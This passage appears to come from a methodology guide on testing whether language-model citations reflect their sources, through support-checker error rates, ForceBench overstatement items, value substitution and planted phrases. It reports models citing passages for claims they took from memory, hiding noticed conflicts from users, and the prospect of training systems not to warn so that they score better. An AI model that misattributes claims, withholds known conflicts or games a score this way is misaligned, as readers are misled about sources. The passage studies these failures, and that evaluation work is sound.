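Statisticians call $q_1$ sensitivity and $q_0$ specificity, and combine them in Youden's index, $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses at random.

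Goo and colleagues measured both rates for their five checkers on 208 pairs from SciFact. The last column follows from their figures.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted ($q_1$) | Unsupported claims rejected ($q_0$) | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations | 90% | 54% | 0.44 |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a system that answers scientific questions | 50% | 92% | 0.42 |
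| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 0.38 |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG | 30% | 96% | 0.26 |
| DeBERTa, an NLI model | 25% | 97% | 0.22 |

DeBERTa did best on mismatched pairs, but it also rejected three quarters of the supported claims. The three checkers that give continuous scores (AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa) scored a supported pair higher than an unsupported one 87 to 90 percent of the time, so they differ less in ability than the table suggests. Much of the difference comes from the score threshold each one uses to accept a claim, which a tester can adjust using labelled pairs.

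The checker should run with the same prompt, cut-off and passage length as in the later tests. Goo and colleagues warn against giving it only the beginning of each passage. Doing so made the unsupported rate several times higher because the evidence often came later in the text.

### ForceBench: a passage against two strengths of claim

Claims that go slightly beyond their source are among the hardest mismatches to detect, and ForceBench covers only these. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, built it from cited answers in existing datasets. Each item has one passage and two claims. The passage warrants the first claim as worded. The second claim keeps the same subject and event but is stronger along one of five axes.

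| Axis | What the passage contains | Warranted claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | An association between sodium valproate in pregnancy and disorders in the child | The drug is associated with the risk | The drug results in the risk |
| Modality | Evidence that men may have been more susceptible to a plague in 1361–1362 | Men may have been more susceptible | Men were more susceptible |
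| Scope | A trial of a seizure drug in children | The result holds for children with the condition | The result holds for patients with the condition |
| Temporal | A count of nine casinos in New Jersey as of 2019 | There were nine as of 2019 | There are currently nine |
| Numeric | A typical range of 1.5 to 2.0 for Ebola's reproduction number (how many people one patient infects on average) | The number is typically 1.5 to 2.0 | The number is 2.0 |

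Wang and colleagues drafted 433 candidate items. Two research assistants independently reviewed each one, using only the passage and ignoring whether the claim was true. They could correct the wording or reject the item if, for instance, the passage supported the stronger claim after all. Cohen's kappa for their decisions was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement for such fine distinctions, but both assistants saw the same suggested claims and axis, which may have made them more likely to agree.

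After they settled their disagreements, 283 items remained. Wang and colleagues then removed 52 surplus items on the relation axis and two in which the stronger claim added an unrelated fact. From the other 229, they selected a test set of 198, with 39 or 40 on each axis. They had looked for passages with a clear limit that a claim could exceed, so the results do not measure how often real answers overstate their sources.

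The checker scores each claim separately. For item $i$, let $s_i^{\text{safe}}$ be the score of the warranted claim and $s_i^{\text{raised}}$ the score of the stronger one. The monotonicity violation rate is the share of the $N$ items in which the stronger claim scores at least as high as the warranted one:

$$\text{MVR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[s_i^{\text{raised}} \ge s_i^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

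Force sensitivity is the average gap between the two scores:

$$\text{FS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(s_i^{\text{safe}} - s_i^{\text{raised}}\right)$$

GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash served as checkers in May 2026. The ordinary prompt asked whether the passage supported the claim. "Fully supported" scored 1, "partially supported" 0.5, and every other label 0. A second prompt named the five axes and asked whether the claim went beyond what the passage warranted. A claim within the limits of the passage scored 1, and anything else scored 0. Across the four models, the violation rate was 47.2 percent with the ordinary prompt (374 of 792 comparisons) and 24.5 percent with the second (194 of 792).

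The second prompt may have given the models a hint, because it named the axes that Wang and colleagues had used to build the benchmark. They therefore tried a version that mentioned the strength of the claim but no axes, and the violation rate was also 24.5 percent. In a further control, they asked the models whether the passage supported the claim but told them to consider irrelevant qualities such as fluency and the placement of the citation, and the rate was 50.9 percent. The improvement seems to come from asking whether the passage warrants the claim exactly as worded, since a longer list of criteria was not enough to produce it.

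### How many of the violations are ties

Wang and colleagues count ties as failures in the violation rate because a checker that gives both claims the same score cannot help anyone choose the better wording. But ties are common when a checker can give only two or three scores, and scoring the stronger claim higher is a different mistake from giving both claims the same score.

Because only two scores were possible, the published figures are enough to calculate how many violations had a gap of zero. Under the prompt that named the axes, the models ordered 598 of the 792 comparisons correctly, each with a gap of exactly 1. If the other 194 all had a gap of zero, the force sensitivity would be 598/792, or 0.755. The reported value is 0.754, which means the stronger claim scored higher in one comparison. The other 193 must be ties or cases where a model gave no usable answer, which Wang and colleagues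 also counted as violations with a gap of zero.

| Prompt | Possible scores | Violation rate | Force sensitivity | Stronger claim scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support question | 3 | 47.2% | 0.333 | Anywhere from 0 to about 309 of 792 |
| Strength of claim, five axes named | 2 | 24.5% | 0.754 | 1 of 792 |
| Strength of claim, no axes named | 2 | 24.5% | 0.753 | 2 of 792 |
| Irrelevant criteria | 2 | 50.9% | 0.480 | 9 of 792 |

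For the ordinary prompt, the same calculation leaves a wide range, from zero to about 309 comparisons in the wrong order. A force sensitivity of 0.333 means that the gaps add up to about 264 points. The 418 correctly ordered comparisons could produce that total by themselves, with a mixture of half-point and full-point gaps. If they all had full-point gaps, about 309 half-point gaps in the wrong direction would bring the total back down to 264. At least 65 of the 374 violations were therefore ties or unusable answers. Most of the rest probably were too, because the models rarely preferred the stronger claim under the other prompts. So the 47.2 percent is not the share of cases in which a model preferred the overstatement.

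A tie can also result from either of two opposite errors. The model may accept both claims, which lets an overstatement through, or reject both, which is too strict with a good citation. Testers using ForceBench should report these two kinds of tie separately, along with the number of comparisons in the wrong order.

Some comparisons are also unfair because the number of possible scores differs. Fewer possible scores lead to more ties, which count as violations. A checker that assigned scores at random would have a violation rate of 50 percent on a continuous scale, 67 percent with three equally likely scores and 75 percent with two. Counting the words that claim and passage share seldom produces exact ties, so its violation rate of 32.8 percent can't be fairly compared with the higher rates of the models with the ordinary prompt. The improvement from 47.2 to 24.5 percent is more convincing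 because the better prompt had fewer scores available. An ordinary yes-or-no support question would have been a useful additional control.

When there are only two scores, force sensitivity equals Youden's $J$, since it is the share of warranted claims accepted minus the share of stronger claims accepted. So with a suitable prompt, these models reached a $J$ of about 0.75 on a difficult kind of mismatch.

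### How accurate checkers are on other mismatches

Earlier benchmarks mostly required checkers to give a yes-or-no verdict. AttributionBench, from 2024, is one of the larger ones, with 17,816 examples labelled as supported or not. Some of the ForceBench passages come from it. Hu and colleagues wanted finer categories, so they built CAQA, a benchmark with 161,174 examples. They took the facts needed to answer a question from a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "subject, relation, object". They deleted one fact to create partial support or replaced the answer to create a contradiction, then used ChatGPT to turn the facts into passages.

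Partial support was the hardest category. The best checker without extra training, GPT-4 with a few worked examples, had an $F_1$ score of 0.79 for full support but only 0.52 for partial support, which checkers often mistook for full support. Hu and colleagues also broke 200 partially supported answers into smaller facts. People found support for 58 percent of these facts, and GPT-4 for 84 percent. Sentences with several facts therefore need care even if the checker assesses each fact separately. GPT-4's overall score without worked examples also fell from 0.69 on single-passage claims to 0.45 on claims that require a chain of facts from several passages.

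Training on CAQA raised most scores above 0.9, but the gains did not carry over well to real answers. Vicuna-13B, an open model, scored 0.93 on CAQA after training but 0.38 on 215 hand-labelled examples from ALCE. Further training on a few ALCE examples raised the ALCE score to 0.52. A high score on artificial mismatches is therefore weak evidence that a checker will perform well on the citations a system actually produces.

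*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared many checkers on four sets of human-labelled summaries. It used balanced accuracy, the average of $q_1$ and $q_0$, on which guessing scores 50 percent. No checker averaged more than 78 percent across the four sets. On FaithBench, whose articles were chosen because earlier checkers had disagreed about their summaries, the best result was 68.8 percent.

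Their own method, FaithJudge, also shows the model other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84 percent. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 summaries with unsupported or contradictory content and accepted 176 of 203 consistent ones. These figures leave out summaries with "benign" additions, which the article does not contain but general knowledge supports. FaithJudge flagged only 34 of those 84 summaries. A citation test should count such additions as unsupported, because the reader will not find them in the source. The method also needs labelled summaries of the same article, which a tester won't have for new documents. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

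A stronger checker does not always help much. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that checks its own citations before it answers, and compares three checkers on 200 questions. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, produced about the same citation quality as a much cheaper NLI model. Both answers and citations got worse when the model that wrote the answers also checked them, which is a good reason to use a separate checker.

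These error rates make some published results hard to interpret. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026), a separate project despite the name, used a DeBERTa NLI model to check citations in medical answers from four language models. The checker found support for only 27 to 41 percent of the citations when the system retrieved three or five abstracts per question. Supplying the correct documents did not raise the rate much, and Ma and colleagues infer that much of the problem lies in how the models cite. They may be right, but a checker that rejects many supported claims would also give low scores whatever documents the models received. Having people label a few hundred of the citations would help distinguish the two explanations. Neither these labels nor a better checker would show whether an answer came from the model's memory, and finding references that do not exist takes a separate check.

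### Correcting a failure rate for the checker's errors

If the tester knows how often the checker errs, they can correct the failure rate it reports. Let $f$ be the true share of unsupported claims and $r$ the share that the checker rejects. The checker rejects a fraction $q_0$ of the unsupported claims and, by mistake, a fraction $1 - q_1$ of the supported ones:

$$r = q_0 f + (1 - q_1)(1 - f)$$

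Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{r - (1 - q_1)}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and is also used to correct results from imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for the share of correct answers. The estimator makes sense only if its denominator, $J$, is above zero.

Suppose a checker rejects 80 of 400 claims, a failure rate of 20 percent, and has the error rates of FaithJudge. Then $q_0 = 322/396 = 0.813$, $q_1 = 176/203 = 0.867$ and

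$$f = \frac{0.200 - 0.133}{0.813 + 0.867 - 1} = \frac{0.067}{0.680} \approx 0.099$$

The corrected failure rate is about 10 percent, half the 20 percent that the checker reported. About 39 of the 400 claims are unsupported, and the checker caught 32 of them. It also wrongly rejected 48 supported claims. With these error rates, the reported rate is too high whenever the true failure rate is below about 42 percent and too low above that. If the checker had rejected fewer than 13.3 percent of the claims, the formula would give a negative number. This can happen by chance, or because the checker's error rates on these claims differ from the rates used in the formula.

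The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty. With $n$ claims in the test, $m_0$ labelled unsupported pairs and $m_1$ labelled supported ones, the variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + f^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + (1-f)^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

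In the example, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 18 percent. The interval around the raw rate, 16 to 24 percent, is much narrower but doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

The formula also helps decide which pairs to label. When failures are rare, $f^2$ is small, and most of the uncertainty from labelling comes from the supported pairs. If 500 of the 599 labelled pairs had been supported and 99 unsupported, the margin would have shrunk from about 8.5 percentage points to 7. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with around ten pairs of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

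The corrected failure rate also depends on which mismatches the tester uses to measure $q_0$. If the tester had used unrelated passages and found a $q_0$ of 98 percent, the corrected rate would be 7.9 percent. With a $q_0$ of 50 percent, which is plausible for subtle overstatements, it would be 18.3 percent. The ladder shows which mistakes a checker can detect, but the error rates for the correction should come from a sample of the system's own citations, labelled by people.

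A support checker's error rate on one dataset can be a badly wrong estimate of its error rate on another. On SciFact, DeBERTa rejected 75 percent of supported claims. At that rate, it would have rejected at least 75 percent of all the citations in the scientific answers that Goo and colleagues tested, but it rejected no more than about 18 percent.

The correction can mislead when a tester compares two systems. Suppose 10 percent of claims are unsupported in both, but the checker wrongly rejects 13.3 percent of the first system's supported claims and 20 percent of the second's, perhaps because the second paraphrases more. The measured failure rates would be about 20 and 26 percent. Correcting both with the first system's error rates would widen the gap to nearly 9 points, although the true failure rates are equal.

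Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of failures differs between the labelled pairs and the test, provided the checker's error rates stay the same. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring $J$ separately for each system, with a confidence interval, before sharing error rates between them.

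The same condition applies to runs with and without an edit. If the checker's error rates are the same in both, its false rejections cancel out, and the corrected attributable rate is the observed difference divided by $J$. With FaithJudge's error rates, an observed difference of 6 percentage points becomes 8.8 after correction. But some edits may change the error rates. A planted phrase adds the claim's words to a passage that does not support it, and shared words are one reason checkers accept bad citations. The labelled pairs for that test should therefore include both edited and unedited passages.

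## Changing a fact in the cited passage

Value substitution provides some evidence of where a claim came from, which a support checker cannot show. The tester replaces a value in the passages with a false one and asks the question again. If the new answer contains the false value, that value came from the passages. If the answer keeps the original value, which should no longer appear in any passage, the model probably took it from parametric memory.

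### The procedure

The steps below follow the version that Abbas and colleagues used.

1. Run the question normally, then save the answer and the passages with their titles.
2. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. Discard the case if the question also contains the value.
4. Choose a false value of the same kind and put it in place of the original everywhere in the passages, including the titles.
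5. Ask the question again with the edited passages and an otherwise identical prompt.
6. Classify the new answer by the values it contains.

In the Eiffel Tower example, 1889 appears in the answer and in passages [1] and [3], but not in the question. The tester changes 1889 to 1893 in the text of both passages and in the title of [3], which becomes "Exposition Universelle (1893)".

Before the second run, the tester should also check that the false value does not already appear in the passages. If [3] mentions the Chicago world's fair of 1893, for instance, the false year should not be 1893. The passages also should not reveal the original date indirectly. [1] might say that the tower was the world's tallest structure for 41 years, until 1930, and [3] might say that the fair marked the centenary of the French Revolution of 1789. A model could work out 1889 from either sentence, but a search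 for "1889" would find neither. The tester has to reword such sentences or drop the question.

| Answer with the edited passages | Classification | The citation |
|---|---|---|
| "The tower was completed in 1893 [1]." | From the passages | Supports the claim |
| "The tower was completed in 1889 [1]." | From memory | Contradicts the claim |
| "The tower was completed in 1889." | From memory | None |
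| "The source gives 1893 [1], but the tower was finished in 1889, so this looks like an error." | Conflict-flagged | Supports the date it follows |
| "The tower was completed in 1889 or 1893 [1]." | Undetermined | Supports one of the two dates |
| "The tower dates from the nineteenth century [1]." | Undetermined | Supports a vaguer claim |

Only the second answer is a clear citation failure. The third also comes from memory, but it does not cite a passage for a date that the passage contradicts. If the system declines to answer, the tester should count that separately as an abstention.

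Unlike in other tests, the original value should appear in nearly every run of the no-edit control. If a system gives the original value, 1889, in only six of ten unedited runs, a single edited run without 1889 is weak evidence that the edit caused its absence.

### Earlier tests with false passages

The method goes back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021). They used software to find answers that were people, places, organisations, dates or numbers, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a different answer of the same type. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan, but the model still answers Germany.

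They included only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. With $p_o$ as the share of edited runs that gave the original answer and $p_s$ as the share that gave the substitute, they defined the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Abbas and colleagues calculate their rates the same way, dividing the number of answers from memory by the number of answers the test could classify.

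The formula leaves out answers that match neither value, and Longpre and colleagues found many of them. Their main model was T5, a Google language model they trained to answer questions from a single passage. It rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. In a sample of 40 answers that matched neither value, 19 did not appear in the passage. For example, when the edited passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

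They also replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". At least 15 percent of the model's answers still matched neither name, partly because strict string matching rejected acceptable variants. Testers who edit names should therefore expect more undetermined answers than those who edit years.

For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) used new passages instead of editing existing ones. They took about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a collection of school science problems and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option. For a question about why a branch floats on water, the passage describes wood as magnetic. An automatic check kept a passage only if it contained every word of the wrong option. The researchers instructed the models they tested to answer using only the information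 provided, so the false answer counted as correct.

GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the original questions correctly without a passage, but when the passage contradicted common knowledge, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5 percent of the time. People gave the passage's answer 95 percent of the time on a subset of the questions. Neither this benchmark nor the 2021 study asked for citations, so the results show how often models depart from a passage but not whether they would still cite it.

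### How often cited claims came from memory

Abbas and colleagues added citations to the test. They ran five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. Each model received 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question. They used the standard ALCE prompt with two worked examples. The false years differed from the true ones by 18 to 40 years.

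Of the 800 answers, 542 to 613 contained a value that could be edited, and 417 to 498 of those gave a classifiable result. The table shows what share of these classifiable claims came from memory, and how many of the claims from memory had a citation in the same sentence.

| Model | Decided claims from memory | Rate | 95% interval | Claims from memory with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 1 of 6 |
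| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 66 of 70 (94%) |

The rate rises with size within the Qwen family, but most of the evidence comes from the low rates of the two smallest models. The intervals for the 3B, 7B and 14B models overlap. Model family seems to matter at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size. Qwen2.5-7B had lower rates on two other datasets, but these are based on very few cases (4 of 89 decided claims on ELI5, whose questions call for long explanations, and 3 of 124 on QAMPARI).

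The two smallest models often gave no citations. The other four attached citations to 93 to 98 percent of the claims they took from the passages, and to claims from memory about as often. A citation from these four models therefore doesn't indicate that a claim came from a passage. They could cite accurately when they used the passages, since 86 to 99.5 percent of those claims pointed to a passage that contained the value.

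After the edit, no passage contains the original value, so none can support it. However, the citation may be for another fact in the same sentence. For a question about who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the tester changed the film's date from 1977 to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B answered that Jerry Reed played the part in the 1977 film and cited three passages. The date came from memory, but the passages may well support the actor's name, which was the answer to the question. The last column therefore gives an upper limit on the share of false citations. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by using questions whose answer is the edited value, such as the one about the Eiffel Tower.

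Abbas and colleagues also used these results to compare ways of detecting, without editing the passage, which claims the model made from memory. None of them was accurate enough to act on.

### The false value affects the rate

A model is more likely to accept a false date if it is close to the true one. Abbas and colleagues tested two of the models with three sizes of change, and the acceptance rate rose with each smaller change. The second column gives example dates for the Eiffel Tower.

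| Change to the date | Example for 1889 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (2 to 5 years) | 1893 | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| Default (18 to 40 years) | 1919 | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| Far (120 to 200 years) | 1739 | 16.3% | 17.6% |

If a model ignored its passages, the size of the change would make no difference. But Qwen2.5-7B's answers were classified as coming from memory more than three times as often with far dates as with near ones. So in roughly 70 percent of the far-date cases classified this way, the model appears to have read the false date and rejected it because it was so far off. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the result as measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, and regard the near dates as the closest approximation to a test of where a claim came from.

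Their software produced some absurd dates even at the default setting. It treated a number as a year only if it fell between 1600 and 2029 and multiplied any other number by a factor, so the passages about the Seljuk Empire dated its beginning to 1866 instead of 1037. Qwen2.5-7B kept 1037. The string matching also made mistakes, such as extracting "000" from "4,000". Removing all 25 decided claims affected by such problems lowered that model's rate only from 8.2 to 8.0 percent.

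A crude substitution can also make a passage incoherent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tried to make the edits more realistic by taking substitutes from datasets in which the same question has several real answers, depending on the interpretation, time or place. Xie and colleagues (2024) went further and used coherent, convincing evidence for the false answer. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), large models readily accepted such evidence, and much of their earlier resistance to altered passages resulted from clumsy edits.

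Newly written passages change the wording along with the fact, though, and the wording has its own effect. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It*, gave 18 models the same false facts in 19 kinds of phrasing. Models were more likely to accept a falsehood in formal language or with an appeal to authority, and less likely if it was hedged or presented as someone's belief. The falsehoods were statements by a user, but the same may apply to retrieved passages. If the tester changes only the value, any change in the answer or citation must come from the value. Using a near date and removing the giveaway sentences keeps this advantage and leaves the passage coherent.

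### Titles, worked examples and other settings

The first version of Abbas and colleagues' test had a serious mistake. Their software edited the text of the passages but not the titles. In a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics", for example, it changed the year in the text to 2029 but left 2016 in the title. If the model copied 2016 from the title, the test wrongly classified the answer as coming from memory.

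The first version of the test classified some answers as coming from memory even though the original value was still visible in a title or in the question. People found the mistake when they checked 97 of the labels without seeing the automatic result. They disagreed with 18 labels, 15 of them because of this mistake. Depending on the experiment, the original value was still visible in 31 to 95 percent of the cases first classified as coming from memory. The corrected version edited titles and excluded questions that contained the value.

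| Model | Dataset | Corrected rate | Uncorrected rate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 4.5% | 14.7% | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 2.4% | 16.2% | 13.8 |

The mistake roughly doubled the rates on ASQA, though it had a smaller effect for Llama, and inflated the rates on the other two datasets even more. It also made the results look consistent across datasets, which the researchers at first took for a real finding. Testing with an invented tower, whose date no model could have memorised, would probably have exposed the mistake early.

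Worked examples in the prompt also raised the rate, from 5.4 percent with none to 12.6 percent with four on Qwen2.5-7B. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to cite more readily, which gives it more citable claims to get wrong. The rate was 9.1 percent with one retrieved passage and 7.7 percent with ten, a difference well within chance.

A published rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the size of the change and the prompt. Depending on these settings, the rate for the same 7-billion-parameter model can range from about 5 to 16 percent. That is a spread of nearly 12 percentage points, compared with 14.5 points across all six models at the default settings.

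### When the model points out the conflict

Some answers can't be classified simply as following the passage or the model's memory. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the date in the edited passages, December 20, 2029, with two citations. It added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error in the information provided.

Abbas and colleagues call an answer conflict-flagged if it gives both the passage's value and the model's own value and includes an objection to the source. Their software searched each answer for the two values and for wording that expressed an objection. It found 140 conflict-flagged answers from Qwen2.5-14B (25.7 percent of that model's records), five from Llama-3.1-8B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and none from the smaller models.

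They wrote the list of objecting phrases after reading answers from Qwen2.5-14B, so it may have missed objections that other models phrased differently. But there was other evidence of a real difference between the 14B and 7B models. Among the answers that the original rule could not classify, 58 percent of the 14B model's contained both values, compared with 16 percent of the 7B model's. About four fifths of the 14B model's flagged answers involved an ordinary past year, so it was not just rejecting future years. It still flagged 43 answers with near dates, compared with 193 with far dates.

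How the tester scores these answers can change the result substantially. Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages because the answers report the false value, which gives Qwen2.5-14B a rate of 13.3 percent. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 20 percent (56 of 280). Counting them as failures would raise it to 47 percent (196 of 420) and make the model look by far the worst of the six.

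That last method would penalize a model for warning the reader. A flagged answer gives the reader the source's date, a reason to doubt it and another date to look up. A model that copied 1893 without comment would pass the test, and its reader wouldn't learn of the problem. If warnings counted as failures, a developer could improve a system's score by training it not to give them. Testers should therefore put conflict-flagged answers in a separate category and read them to check which value each one presents as correct and which value the citation is attached to. An answer that says 1893 is wrong but cites [1] for 1889 still has a false citation.

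Newer and larger models don't always give such warnings. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, false documents on questions that all five could answer unaided. In a multiple-choice test, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. The most common failure was to accept the false document without comment. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user.

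In a second experiment, the models had to use the documents for realistic writing tasks. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so models seem least likely to warn about the errors that are hardest for readers to notice.

A test of warnings also needs a control with no edits, because models sometimes give warnings about correct documents. Luo and colleagues found occasional warnings when there was no deliberate error. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) describes a suitable control, which keeps the same question and number of passages but contains no conflict.

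### Comparison with human judgement

Abbas and colleagues had three graduate students from their institution, none of whom had worked on the paper, check the corrected labels. Each student read the same 120 cases from Qwen2.5-14B, chosen to balance the two classes. The students saw the question, the edited passages and the answer, but not which value the test had changed or how it had classified the answer.

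The students' majority verdict matched the automatic label in 82.8 percent of the 116 cases that had a majority, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.658. Kappa between pairs of students was only 0.486 to 0.604, so the automatic labels agreed with the majority better than the students agreed with one another. A kappa of 0.658 is respectable, but any single label could still be wrong.

In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the test classified the answer as coming from the passages, while the students thought it came from memory. The other two were the reverse. In 15 of the 18, the answer followed the passage while objecting to it, so most of the disagreement is about how to classify these answers. Abbas and colleagues think the students mistook plainly false answers for the model's own errors, even when the answers repeated the passage accurately. The students may also have treated the objection as a sign of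 memory, which is reasonable, since the model needs some knowledge of its own to object.

The sample came from the model with by far the most flagged answers, so agreement may be better on the other five models, but nobody has checked.

Some of the labels may be wrong. Without any passages, the models could produce the original value for only 33 to 84 percent of the claims classified as coming from memory, depending on the model. For the rest, the topic and names in the passages may have helped the model recall the value, or the value may have remained in the passages in a form that the software did not recognise. The share was lower in every model for claims classified as coming from the passages, at 10 to 60 percent, so the labels match what the models can produce without passages, but imperfectly.

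### Does keeping the original value count as a failure?

A model that detects a false date in the passage and gives the right one has done what many users would want. The test classifies this answer as coming from memory, which is accurate for the edited run. But the model may still have relied on the passage in the original run, as in the earlier example of Berlin and Hamburg.

Whether a model should override a passage depends partly on its instructions. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested models under different prompts, pairing questions about news events with passages that supported a false answer. One prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to settle any conflict in favour of the answer they believed correct. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 42.7 percent of the time for events before its training cutoff. Another prompt told the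 models to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or abstain, and the figure rose to 74.8 percent. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the figure rose from 33.9 to 87.0 percent.

Under the first prompt, a model that kept the right answer was following its instructions. *FaithEval* would count this as an error, because its prompt restricts models to the passage. Lai and Huang always treat the true answer as correct, so a model that scores well on one benchmark may score badly on the other. A tester should use the deployed system's prompt and judge the answer by that prompt's instructions.

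The objection is weaker for citations. A model may be right to reject the edited date, 1893, but it should then stop citing the edited passage for 1889. The four larger models in Abbas and colleagues' test nearly always attached a citation anyway. Some of those citations may have belonged to other facts in the sentence, but where the edited value was the answer, the cited source contradicted the claim. If the passage had not been edited, a citation attached in the same way would have looked correct.

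### What the published rates leave out

The rates exclude undetermined answers. About 125 of Qwen2.5-14B's roughly 545 records were undetermined. Its rate of 13.3 percent would rise to about 33 percent if all of these answers had come from memory and fall to about 10 percent if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is much wider than the published confidence interval, which reflects only the number of decided claims.

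They also cover only claims with dates and other numbers. Longpre and colleagues found that when the substitute was of a different type, their model kept the original answer more often if it was a number than if it was a name. On questions similar to those in its training, it kept the original number at least 83 percent of the time when a name or place replaced that number in the passage. If current models behave similarly, tests with dates may overestimate how often names come from memory. However, those substitutions were nonsensical, and the result comes from a small model trained in 2021. Explanations, causes and comparisons are even harder to test, because there is no single string to replace.

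Nobody has published this test, with citations, for a model above 14 billion parameters. Other studies give some reason to expect higher rates in larger models. Longpre and colleagues found that, on questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorization ratio rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Du and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that larger ones tended to follow false statements in the prompt less than smaller ones. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the other three models, but they still followed the false document in most cases on every dataset except *FaithEval*.

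None of those three studies required models to cite sources, and a model that relies more on its memory might also cite more accurately. Anyone who controls the passages could test this by running value substitution on a larger closed model.

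## Copying the claim's words into a different passage

In the planted-phrase test, the tester copies a few of the claim's words into a passage that does not support it, asks the question again, and checks whether the citation moves. The citation should stay where it was, because this test, unlike value substitution, leaves the supporting passage unchanged, and the copied words add no evidence. Staying in place under this change is the second of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation.

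### The procedure on the Eiffel Tower question

The steps below follow Khan and Bhuyan, with two checks for support added (steps 2 and 4).

1. Run the question normally and save the answer and the passages.
2. Pick a claim and a passage that the answer does not cite for it. Read the passage to make sure that it does not support the claim.
3. Copy a short phrase from the claim to the end of that passage.
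4. Read the edited passage alone and confirm that it still does not support the claim.
5. Ask the question again with the edited passage and an otherwise identical prompt.
6. Find the sentence in the new answer that makes the same claim, and record its citation.

Khan and Bhuyan choose the four consecutive words with the most characters. In "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", these are "Eiffel Tower was completed", with 23 characters. The next longest phrase, "Tower was completed in", has 19. The chosen phrase suits the test because it omits the year. If the tester adds it to the end of [5], the article on Tokyo Tower, the passage still doesn't give 1889 as the Eiffel Tower's completion date. Passage [3] would be a poor choice because it already gives 1889, so switching the citation to it would be correct.

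| Answer after planting the phrase in [5] | Result |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 [1]." | The citation stayed |
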